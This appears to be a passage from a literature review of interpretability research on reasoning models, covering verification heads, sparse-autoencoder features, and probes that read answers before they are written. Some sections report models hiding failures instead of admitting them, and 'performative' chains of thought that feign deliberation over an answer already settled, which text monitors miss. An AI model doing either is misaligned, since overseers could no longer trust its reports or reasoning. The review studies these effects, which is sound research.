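In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found something similar in four small chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, none of them trained as a reasoning model. They showed the models short solutions to sums such as 5 + 8, some with a wrong number, and traced the components that led to the answer "valid" or "invalid". All four relied on "consistency heads" in the lower and middle layers, which check whether the solution's numbers match as written. The models computed the sum itself mostly in higher layers,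 too late for those heads to use it. When the researchers fed activations from higher layers back into lower ones, the models caught many more errors.

Ordinary training therefore probably already teaches models to compare numbers. The Countdown team tested this by showing Qwen2.5-3B, without reinforcement learning, five worked examples in the rigid format. The model could then solve puzzles in the same style. Switching off the heads that attend to the target disabled its checking almost completely, if one counts cases where it first rejected a right answer and later accepted it. Switching off the three heads from layer 17 had a weaker effect. The team suspects that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads. That may be right, but the team chose those three heads for their role in the trained model, so one would expect them to matter less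 in any other model.

The team also translated the small model's probe into the activation space of a larger distilled model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and found similar "success" and "incorrect" units. The attention heads involved in checking were much less concentrated than in the small model. The team switched off 552 of the 1,920 heads, then only a selected 351 of those, which disrupted checking more. Even then, the model usually recovered: it would label a correct answer "not 62", then write "Wait", redo the comparison and accept the answer. A larger model trained on varied text seems to have a second way to catch the mistake, which the Countdown model either never learned or never used.

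### Tic-tac-toe before and after training

Checking a Countdown answer takes little more than matching. Tic-tac-toe requires some strategy, and it has only 5,478 legal positions, so a program can list them all with the best moves in each. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used GRPO to train three chat models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to choose moves. The best of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose a best move 8% of the time before training and about 76% of the time after. It did nearly as well on new positions as on those it had trained on, so it had not simply memorised the answers.

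They then trained probes on the middle layer before and after reinforcement learning. The scores below range from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

| Property of the position | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Early, middle or late in the game | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Legal or impossible position | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Pattern along a row, column or diagonal | 0.861 | 0.856 |
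| Strategic situation, such as "must block" | 0.686 | 0.684 |

Accuracy on the task rose ninefold after training, but probes found no information in the model's activations that they couldn't find before. Training changed how that information was arranged. In a two-dimensional map of the middle-layer activations, the dominant feature was whose turn it was before training and the stage of the game afterwards. Nagar and Tan conclude that reinforcement learning reorganised existing information and made the model rely more on information already in the prompt. The model also chose matching moves on rotated or mirrored versions of a board only about 57% of the time. A player who understood the symmetry would do so whenever there was a single best move.

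Maps of this kind can distort distances, so Nagar and Tan also measured the largest axis of variation in the raw activations. The share of that variation explained by whose turn it was fell from 15% to 6%, but the share explained by the stage of the game stayed near 20%. This supports the finding that the activations became less organised by turn, but their apparent reorganisation by game stage may be partly an artefact of the map.

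To find which layers determine the model's move, Nagar and Tan copied activations between pairs of boards that differed only in the position of one piece. Copying at layer 25 of 28 made the model play the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without copying and 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. Copying at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. They infer that the late layers determine the move and the reorganised middle layers do not. The late-layer result is solid, but the null results are harder to interpret because they replaced activations only at the position where the answer appears. Information about the board at earlier tokens stayed in place and could still reach the answer through later layers.

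The bigger gap is in where the probes looked. They read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. If it works out a threat while writing, no probe in the table would register it. Nagar and Tan acknowledge this, and some of the model's traces do contain explicit plans of the form "if Player 2 plays here, Player 1 must block". (The same traces often misdescribe the board.)

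Reinforcement learning can teach a model something new without giving it new information. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers. The models then solved 68% to 75% of puzzles with five numbers, given 32 tries at each. In another run, the researchers removed every training puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C, along with its four-number extensions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to use these forms anyway. The base model could already write such expressions, but it hardly ever did so on the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times as many attempts as training allowed. So reinforcement learning taught the model when to use forms it could already write, which is a real gain in ability.

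A comparison of attention heads supports the same conclusion. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by imitation and, separately, with GRPO, and mapped the active heads every 100 steps. Imitation added many heads that stayed active. GRPO switched heads in and out as the reward rose and fell, and ended with a small set of new ones. Their tests of what individual heads do are less convincing. Removing the new heads from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B lowered its 2024 AIME score from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30, and removing them from the 7-billion-parameter version raised the score. Later sections cover the evidence from larger models that reinforcement learning reuses abilities of the base model.

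### Carrying the findings to large models

It is unclear whether the Countdown circuit would appear again if the team retrained the same small model, let alone whether it exists in DeepSeek-R1. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, give reason to doubt that it would reappear. They ran one Countdown recipe 20 times on Qwen2.5-1.5B, starting from a version that had learned by imitation to report its failures. Training with GRPO then rewarded only correct solutions. The 20 models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Changing only how the hardware grouped and rounded its sums, with the same random seed and data, moved that share from 19% to 85%.

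These models differ in whether they admit failure after reinforcement learning, so studying only one could have led a researcher to conclude confidently that training preserves this honesty or that it destroys it. Checking may be more stable than admitting failure, because a Countdown model that can't recognise a solution will rarely earn the reward. Feng and colleagues found that a fixed phrase became almost perfectly repeatable once training tied it to an explicit cue. However, the circuit described above comes from a single trained model, and the heads that carry out checking could differ from run to run even if the behaviour is stable.

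Narrow training can also leave traces in a model's activations that broad training wouldn't. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, that researchers had trained on narrow material such as false facts about baking. The difference in activations before and after training revealed the subject of the training, even on the first few words of unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the effect. None of these were reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, so the result isn't direct evidence about models trained on Countdown. But a model that has practised one puzzle thousands of times, in one format, may well have the same problem.

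A small model can provide a precise hypothesis to test in other models. When this was tried on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the units carried over fairly well, but the small set of heads did not, and the larger model tended to catch its own error, a behavior the small model showed no sign of. Large RL-trained models do seem to rely on checking. *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems*, which studies gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, identifies self-verification as an important influence on whether their strategic reasoning succeeds. A head that looks for a matching number in the prompt could do only part of the checking in that puzzle, because the model has to check moves against rules and a changing position.

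## Features found by sparse autoencoders in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3

Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on much larger models than those in the Countdown work, including the full DeepSeek-R1, and searched for features related to reasoning. The main dispute is whether these features are labeled correctly, since a feature labeled "backtracking" may respond only to words that usually accompany backtracking.

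### Training a dictionary and labelling its features

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained an SAE on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a distilled model. They ran the model over a billion tokens of text, half from everyday chatbot conversations and half from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and took the activations at layer 19. Each activation vector x has 4,096 numbers. The SAE turns it into 65,536 feature strengths f, then tries to rebuild the original vector from them:

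f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the matrices to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖W_dec,i‖

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises every active feature in proportion to its strength. After training, about 85 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction captured 84.2% of the variance in the activations. An analysis of the features alone therefore misses the remaining 16%. Some newer SAEs drop the second term and keep only the K strongest features for each token.

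Researchers usually label a feature based on the passages where it is most active. They may also check which words the feature's direction makes more likely, or steer the model with the feature and describe how the text changes. These methods don't measure how often the model backtracks while a "backtracking" feature is inactive.

### Goodfire's dictionaries for the full R1

*Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the first SAEs for the full 671-billion-parameter R1, which was trained with both reinforcement learning and imitation. Goodfire trained one SAE on a custom set of reasoning data and a second on OpenR1-Math, a large set of mathematical reasoning. It released both, with databases of the passages that most activate each feature, because few outside researchers can run a model this large.

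Goodfire reports many features in DeepSeek-R1 for behaviour typical of reasoning models, including backtracking. It presents them as selected examples and gives no figures for how reliably they track that behaviour. It also didn't train a matching sparse autoencoder on DeepSeek-V3-Base, so the features can't show what reinforcement learning added.

Goodfire normally steers a model from the first token of its response, but steering R1 worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English chains of thought begin with "Okay,". Near the end of this opening, Goodfire also found attention sinks, tokens with far higher average activation than normal that usually occur at the very start of a response. Goodfire hypothesizes that the opening was so common in R1's training that the model treats it as part of the prompt.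 The position of the attention sinks fits this hypothesis, but Goodfire had not yet studied the cause systematically.

The second oddity is that, as steering strength increased, the behaviour produced by some R1 features appeared and then vanished, and R1 went back to answering as it would have without steering. The text became incoherent only at still higher strengths. In an ordinary model, amplifying a feature for dogs makes the text more and more about dogs until it becomes incoherent. One of Goodfire's examples used a feature labelled "Answer Quickly" to shorten R1's thinking about the meaning of life.

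Goodfire suggests that R1 implicitly recognises when its activations are badly disturbed and corrects for this, perhaps because its training rewarded noticing confusion. Two results from distilled models are compatible with this. Ward and colleagues found that random noise made R1-Distill-Llama-8B write "Wait" more often. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, suppressed the three most active SAE features in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. This damaged the formatting of its mathematics, and suppressing one of the features produced longer, more repetitive text with more remarks about the model's own reasoning. But neither result shows a model returning to its original answer. A simpler possible explanation is that later layers respond to a feature only within the range of strengths they normally receive. One could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether R1 shows signs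 of detecting an error at the strengths where the steered behaviour disappears.

### ReasonScore and the features of a distilled model

With 65,536 features, reading every label is impractical. Galichin and colleagues therefore compared R1's reasoning with reference solutions to the same problems, and picked ten words that R1 used far more often and that signal doubt, reflection or a new idea. They then looked at a small window around each such word, from two tokens before it to three after. Their ReasonScore for a feature is

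ReasonScore = (share of activation inside the windows) × H^0.7 − (share of activation outside them)

A share is the feature's average activation divided by the total for all features. H measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words. It is 0 if the feature responds to only one word and 1 if it responds equally to all ten.

Suppose a feature has a share of 0.10% inside the windows and 0.02% outside. If it responds equally to all ten words, its score is 0.08%. If it responds equally to only two, H is 0.30 and the score falls to about 0.02%. If it responds to only one, the score is negative. The formula screens out a feature that detects only "wait", but it would give a very high score to one that detects all ten words.

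The researchers inspected the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and judged that 46 matched uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then steered with one feature at a time, adding twice that feature's maximum activation, and measured accuracy by majority vote over four answers. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Feature added | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Tokens of thinking on MATH-500 |
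|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 93.2 | 50.0 | 3,900 |
| 4395 | 56.7 | 95.4 | 52.0 | 4,100 |
| 16778 | 56.7 | 94.0 | 51.0 | 4,700 |
| 61104 | 66.7 | 95.0 | 53.0 | 3,600 |
| 3942 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 46.5 | 3,400 |

The paper's abstract reports a 2.2% gain in accuracy and reasoning traces 20.5% longer, both on MATH-500, but these figures come from different features. Feature 4395 gave the largest gain, while feature 16778 gave the longest traces and a gain of only 0.8 points. Feature 61104 improved accuracy on all three tests with slightly shorter traces, so longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the gains.

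The gains are also small, given how the researchers chose the features. They first tested all 46 features on MATH-500, where nine raised accuracy by at least half a point and eight lowered it by up to four points. They then reported results for the nine best and for feature 3942, which shortens the reasoning. A gain of 2.2 points is 11 problems out of 500, and choosing the best of 46 features will produce some gains by chance. The AIME and GPQA results are better evidence because the researchers didn't use them to choose the features, though the largest AIME gain is four problems out of 30.

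To find out whether the features exist only in reasoning models, Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, with ordinary text. They then continued training it on reasoning text, on the distilled model's activations, or on both in turn. They counted a feature as present if the new SAE contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7.

| Activations used to train the dictionary | Share of the 46 features present |
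|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary text | 0% |
| Distilled model, ordinary text | 0% |
| Base model, reasoning text | 4% |
| Distilled model, reasoning text | 60% or 51%, depending on the order of training |

The contrast between 4% and 60% is the strongest evidence in the paper. If the features were plain word detectors, the base model should yield many of them when it reads the same words. But the original dictionary also came from the distilled model reading reasoning text, so almost any of its features might reappear best under those conditions. Tracing features unrelated to reasoning through the same stages would show how much of the contrast this explains. The method also missed at least 40% of the features in the model they came from, and Ward and colleagues' backtracking vectors for the same two models had a similarity of 0.74, above the threshold used here. A feature's absence from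 the base model's dictionary therefore doesn't mean the base model has no related direction. The comparison also concerns only imitation training, because R1-Distill-Llama-8B had no reinforcement learning.

### A feature for surprise

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose that models such as R1 and QwQ-32B reason well because they simulate a discussion between different perspectives. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to label chains of thought on 8,262 problems and found that an updated R1 asked and answered its own questions more often than the chat model DeepSeek-V3, by about 35 percentage points after controlling for text length.

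The steering experiments used R1-Distill-Llama-8B, not R1 or QwQ. Feature 30939 was chosen from a 32,768-feature SAE trained on general web text, after a search for features active mostly in conversation and near the start of a sentence. It responds to words like "Oh!", and a language model labelled it a marker of surprise, realisation or acknowledgment. On 1,024 Countdown puzzles, adding this feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while subtracting it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

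Steering randomly chosen features had a much smaller effect, so the result is unlikely to come from simply disturbing the model. The steered model also checked its work, backtracked and set subgoals more often, but in a statistical model of the results, these behaviors accounted for only about a fifth of the effect on accuracy.

The effect is large but is weak evidence for a society of perspectives. Adding the feature raised the score by almost 28 points, whereas subtracting it lowered the score by only about three, so the model seems to rely little on the feature when it solves puzzles without steering. Countdown answers are also easy to check, so steering the model towards "Wait" and "Another idea" could help simply by producing more attempts.

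When Kim and colleagues rewarded small base models for accuracy, the models' outputs began to include self-questioning and shifts in perspective, which were not rewarded. Accuracy rose faster during reinforcement learning if Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B had first been trained on conversational reasoning rather than monologues. This difference supports a link between conversational text and learning, regardless of what feature 30939 represents.

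### Dictionaries for Qwen3

In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team released 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, covering every layer. The SAEs for the three Qwen3 models, which have 1.7, 8 and 30 billion parameters, were trained on the base models. Of the seven models, only Qwen3.5-27B had further training after pretraining. The release therefore includes no SAEs for a post-trained Qwen3 reasoning model, and none for Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B, which were trained with reinforcement learning.

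Most of the team's own examples concern behaviours other than reasoning. When a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, the researchers found a highly active Chinese-language feature, and suppressing it removed the Chinese. They also used features tied to repetition to generate examples of endless repetition, which reinforcement learning could then penalise. Researchers studying reasoning could use the dictionaries as a base-model starting point for comparisons like Galichin and colleagues'.

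Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, trained sparse autoencoders on the finished Qwen3-8B and on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Neither model was itself trained with reinforcement learning. For each of five strategies, including backtracking, they shortlisted features that promote its typical keywords, then kept the one that steered best in a trial. On AIME problems, language-model judges found that steering produced more of the intended strategy in 76% of cases, compared with 62% for difference-of-means vectors and 41% for directly raising the probability of the keywords. The features must therefore do more than promote keywords, although the judges may still have responded partly to wording. Steering towards a different strategy also corrected some wrong solutions, raising accuracy by 7 percentage points.

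### Testing whether features follow reasoning or its vocabulary

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) begins with a mathematical reason for doubt. Suppose the activation during reasoning is

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is a fixed direction for a cue such as "wait", and g is everything else about the reasoning, spread at random over many other directions. With an ideal dictionary, the sparsity penalty shrinks each coordinate by λ/2 and sets the small ones to zero. Take a = b = 1, λ/2 = 0.2 and 100 other directions. The cue keeps 0.8 of its strength. The rest has the same total size, but a typical coordinate is only about 0.1, so the penalty removes nearly all of it and leaves about 1% of its squared length.

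The result depends on the assumption that reasoning has no stable direction apart from the cue, and much of the dispute is about whether that is true. Ma and colleagues present the result as motivation for their experiments, not as proof about real SAEs.

They require a genuine reasoning feature to be more active on reasoning than on other text, to stay inactive on ordinary text that merely contains words typical of reasoning, and to stay active on reworded reasoning. They tested six models. Only R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a reasoning model, and for that one they used Galichin and colleagues' dictionary. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from web text.

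Next they inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into the web text, for example three tokens in a passage of 64. In the 14 main combinations, between 45% and 90% of the features became more active. For Galichin and colleagues' dictionary, the figures were 77% and 59% on the two reasoning datasets. These include small effects, and the shares with a large effect, at least 0.8 standard deviations, were 46% and 25%.

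Gemini 3 Pro wrote counterexamples for the features that did not react. One feature in Gemma-3-4B was active when a model broke a calculation into parts. It was also active on a passage about packing china and wrapping the plates separately, but not on a reworded version of the calculation. None of these 248 features, 40 of which came from the distilled model, met all three requirements.

Another result supports this conclusion. In the Gemma-3 models, the lists of 100 features from the two reasoning datasets shared only 11 to 32 features, whereas a feature for reasoning in general should appear on both lists.

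The counterexamples are less decisive than they appear from the count of zero. Packing china in a sensible order involves planning, so a planning feature should perhaps activate on text about it. Some rewordings also turn a first-person attempt at a problem into a summary of its solution, which removes the process a feature might track. Gemini had up to ten attempts to find counterexamples for each feature, and the study doesn't report whether any feature known to represent an abstract idea would pass the same test. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, but a model may backtrack because of an error thousands of tokens earlier.

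Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by how strongly they separate two kinds of text. Reasoning could still be spread across many features, or one feature could mix a cue with something deeper.

### What the critique means for the positive results

Ma and colleagues' findings cast the most doubt on the labels in Galichin and colleagues' study. They ranked features differently, so they did not specifically test the 46 features in that study. But ReasonScore starts from a list of words, so it is at least as likely to select features that detect words. The changes in accuracy and length and the contrast between the base and distilled models don't depend on the labels, but they may come more from R1's writing style than from a mechanism for reflection. Ma and colleagues found that steering three features left accuracy unchanged or lowered it, but they used Gemma-3-12B,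 so this doesn't contradict the gains in the distilled model.

The same objection applies to Goodfire's backtracking features, because their labels are based on passages where they are active, and nobody in this exchange tested them with reworded text. Goodfire's two observations about steering R1 don't depend on those labels. Kim and colleagues already describe their feature as a marker that responds to words like "Oh!", so the critique doesn't challenge the label, but it weakens the inference from that marker to a society of perspectives. Fang and colleagues' features are still useful for controlling the model even if they don't represent the strategies they produce.

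*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) comes closest to a reply. It cites the critique and trains SAEs on chunks of text instead of single tokens. The researchers fixed each feature's threshold in advance, then removed the verbal cues from passages while preserving the reasoning. The chunk-level backtracking feature still detected 66% of these passages, whereas the features from two token-level dictionaries detected fewer than 5%. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) reports that features for whole reasoning steps predict whether a step is correct at least 10% better than always guessing the more common answer, which is a weak baseline. (A later section describes small sentence-level autoencoders that sort reasoning behaviours.) The R1 and Qwen3 dictionaries described above all work on single tokens, so the chunk-level result strengthens the doubts about their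 labels. It also suggests that SAEs can detect backtracking from more than its vocabulary.

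## Probes that read a model's answer before it is written

A chain of thought may propose several answers before the final one. Researchers have trained some probes to predict whether an answer the model has just proposed is correct, and others to predict which answer the model will finally give. For example, if the right option is B but the model is going to choose C, a good final-answer probe predicts C even though a good correctness probe gives C a low score.

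### Is the proposed answer correct?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained correctness probes on five R1-Distill models and on QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning. They split each chain of thought at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", then used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract the answer from each piece and mark it right or wrong. The probe used the last layer's activations at the end of a piece to estimate the probability that its answer was right. A linear probe was enough in many cases.

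The main measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that the probe scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes on R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached 0.82 on grade-school word problems (GSM8K), 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. Probes on larger models generally did better. Plain accuracy is a less useful measure. The R1-Distill-Llama-8B probe peaked at 79% accuracy on MATH, but about 77% of the model's proposed answers were right, so accepting every answer would have done nearly as well.

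The probes were also fairly well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers they rated 80% likely to be right were right. The average gap between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.01 to 0.14 across models and datasets, and 0.03 to 0.13 for QwQ-32B. The probes did worse on kinds of problems they weren't trained on. A probe trained on MATH had a gap of 0.28 on AIME, and one trained on GSM8K had an AUC of only 0.56 on the logic puzzles.

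Probes can detect some of the signal before the model has written the answer. Probe accuracy was 14 points below its peak a tenth of the way through a piece, and 10 points below halfway through. An early probe might only be detecting the problem's difficulty. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) balances problem difficulty to rule this out, and still reports a signal within the first few reasoning tokens.

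Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to end the reasoning early, stopping R1-Distill-Llama-8B at the first answer the probe rated above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the model used 24% fewer tokens on MATH and scored 88.2%, against 88.6% without early stopping. With a threshold of 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave accuracy up to 5 points lower for a similar number of tokens.

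They conclude that reasoning models encode information about correctness but use it poorly. This may apply more to distilled models, since Cheng and colleagues found that activity along a confidence direction correlated with stopping in two RL-trained models but not in a distilled one.

A readable signal may also be useless for improving the reasoning. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch to imitate Countdown searches written by a program. By the end of a search, probes predicted success with an AUC of about 0.94. The researchers tried steering along directions from probes, differences of means and direct optimisation for correct answers, but no method consistently improved the model's reasoning. This is compatible with the verification circuit described earlier, where pushing along a probe's direction could change the model's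 verdict on an answer, because changing the verdict doesn't help the model find a better answer.

### RL-trained and distilled models as verifiers

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, built a verifier simple enough to show how cleanly a model's activations separate right from wrong. For each solution, it subtracts the activations at the start of the chain of thought from those at the end, in every layer:

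Δh = h_end − h_start

It averages Δh over 10,000 correct solutions and over 10,000 wrong ones, and accepts a new solution if its Δh is closer to the correct average. This rule was right for 80.9% of the 2024 AIME solutions by Nemotron-1.5B, an RL-trained model. GPT-4o was right 58.6% of the time when judging only the text after the chain of thought.

Liang and colleagues then ranked 64 solutions to each AIME problem and took a majority vote among the best 16. The ranking used the activations of a model reading the solutions, which could be a different model from the one that wrote them. When the distilled models Deepseek-7B and Qwen3-4B ranked their own solutions, the result at best barely matched a plain majority vote. Ranking Deepseek-7B's solutions by the activations of Nemotron-1.5B, which was trained with RL, raised the score from 76.7% to 80.0%. Ranking Qwen3-4B's solutions by the activations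 of Polaris-4B, also RL-trained, gave 83.3%, compared with 80.0% when Qwen3-4B ranked them itself. Liang and colleagues suggest that imitation trains a model only on correct reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning also penalises wrong attempts and so pushes correct and incorrect reasoning apart.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The test has 30 problems, so each of these gains is a single problem. The ranking also produced a one-problem gain for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which is a distilled model. Zhang and colleagues found a clear signal in distilled models using trained probes, so reinforcement learning may at most make the separation cleaner rather than add the information.

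### Which answer will the model give?

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b. The first is an updated version of the full R1, which was trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained the second with reinforcement learning. Both models answered four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which is much harder.

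At each point in a chain of thought, the researchers predicted the final answer in three ways. The first used a probe on the model's activations up to that point. In the second, forced answering, they cut the chain off, made the model answer at once and recorded the probability of each letter. The third used a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the chain so far and named the option the model seemed to have chosen, or answered "N/A" if the text did not show one. The researchers told the monitor not to solve the question itself.

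If the probe and the forced answer are right long before the monitor, the answer is already predictable while the question still appears open in the text. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. In one example, R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B over 90% from the first step, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

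Linear probes on single tokens were nearly useless for this. On R1 and MMLU-Redux they averaged 31.85% accuracy, with chance at about 28%. An attention probe reached 87.98%. It gives each token so far a weight and classifies the weighted average:

w_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ_s exp(q · h_s)

scores for A to D = W Σ_t w_t h_t

The attention probe learns q, which determines how much each token counts, and W, which converts the weighted average into scores. Suppose a model settles on option B at token 400 and then discusses option D until token 900. The activations at token 900 may contain little about B, but the attention probe can still put most of its weight on token 400. The linear probe's failure suggests that R1 doesn't encode its answer at every token.

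To quantify performativity, Boppana and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the chain and compared the slopes in each twentieth of its length:

performativity = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.80 to 0.95 over the whole chain, while the monitor's rises steadily from 0.30 to 0.95. The slopes are 0.15 and 0.65, so performativity is 0.50. If both rose at the same rate, performativity would be 0.

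| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the easy questions, the probe could predict the answer almost from the start, and the monitor, which reads the text, caught up later. On the hard ones, R1's answer became predictable only as the reasoning went on, and the probe and the monitor improved at the same rate. The contrast is weaker for gpt-oss-120b, whose figure for hard questions is about half its figure for easy ones. The researchers trained the probes on MMLU-Redux and applied them unchanged to GPQA-Diamond, which might have made them less accurate there, but forced answering, which needs no training, gives the same pattern.

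Because the measure compares slopes, it doesn't detect a constant gap between the probe and the monitor. A probe that stayed 0.2 ahead throughout would score 0. R1's 0.012 therefore means that the two methods improved at nearly the same rate, though there may still have been a gap between them.

Probes could read answers earlier in larger models. On MMLU-Redux, the best probe's accuracy averaged over the chain was 55% for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 64% for the 7-billion-parameter version, 72% for 14 billion, 73% for 32 billion and 88% for the full R1. This is probably because large models can recall answers that small ones have to work out. But the full R1 also differs from the 32-billion-parameter model in training, because the distilled models had no reinforcement learning.

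### Backtracking, confidence and stopping early

Boppana and colleagues tested whether R1's backtracking is for show by checking whether it is just as frequent when the answer is never in doubt. They had Gemini mark each backtrack, reconsideration and sudden realisation. In 215 of R1's 522 chains on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These chains had 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. For gpt-oss-120b, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

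According to the paper's abstract, these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts, but the figures show a rate only about twice as high in those responses. Question difficulty could explain some of this difference, since a hard question may cause both low confidence and more backtracking.

A stricter test is whether backtracking and shifts in the probe's confidence happen at about the same time. R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after the probe's confidence shifted by 20 points on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. In gpt-oss-120b, backtracking and similar moments seemed to come before the shifts, and the results changed substantially with the window length and the size of shift that counted. So backtracking is more common in chains where the model is less certain, but a particular "Wait" doesn't reliably mark the moment its answer changed.

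The abstract of Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* reports that early stopping saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. The detailed results for R1 show savings of 68% on MMLU-Redux and 50% on GPQA-Diamond, each with 97% of the original accuracy. The paper's web summary also uses the 68% figure. The savings depend on how much accuracy loss is acceptable. They were also measured on questions with four fixed options, where the probe can supply the answer itself.

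### Does a readable answer mean a settled one?

The probe may be detecting the most plausible answer to the question. R1's final choice was predictable above chance while the model was still reading the question. Because R1 gets most MMLU questions right, a probe that detected the most plausible option would usually match R1's final choice, even if R1 had not yet chosen an answer.

Boppana and colleagues' main control was an attention probe trained on random labels, which scored 28.24%. They take this as evidence that the real probe reads out an answer rather than computing one itself. This control is weak because random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new questions, so even a very powerful probe would fail.

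Questions that the model gets wrong are more informative, because its answer differs from the correct one. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained a similar attention probe on Qwen3-8B, a distilled model. On 102 questions that the model answered incorrectly, the probe output the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time. The probe was therefore tracking the model's own answer, though this could still be an early guess that later reasoning might overturn.

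Han and colleagues also tested whether an answer probe just detects the option the model is about to name. They gave Qwen3.5-4B, with its thinking mode off, puzzles with several named candidates, and read the activations just before the model first mentioned a wrong one. One probe predicted the next name with 96.6% accuracy. A probe of the same type, trained to predict the final answer, was 22.1% accurate, compared with 18.6% for chance. At such points, a probe that confidently predicts a candidate may be detecting only that the model is about to name it.

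For Qwen3-8B on MMLU, the order was reversed. The final-answer probe beat its baseline by 63 points, against 23 for the probe that predicted the next option mentioned. Its lead was already 40 points before the chain of thought had mentioned any option. Han and colleagues could not establish whether the model, the task or the type of probe caused the reversal. Still, this setting is close to that of *Reasoning Theater*, so information about the next word is unlikely to explain the early readings there. Another probe, on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, found almost no early signal. A quarter of the way through, its accuracy was 29.4%, against a baseline of 26.7%, but it was a weaker probe because it saw only 64 tokens at a time.

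Steering can test whether a model uses the information a probe reads. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, probed ordinary Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 chat models just before they began to reason about yes-or-no questions. The probes predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks, and steering along a probe's direction often reversed the answer. In one case the steered model wrote, in support of its new answer, that Lionel Messi was a basketball player. Cox and colleagues think that such directions represent general concepts, such as "implausible", rather than a stored answer. In the one reasoning model they tried, they could predict the answer to some extent but had little success changing it by steering.

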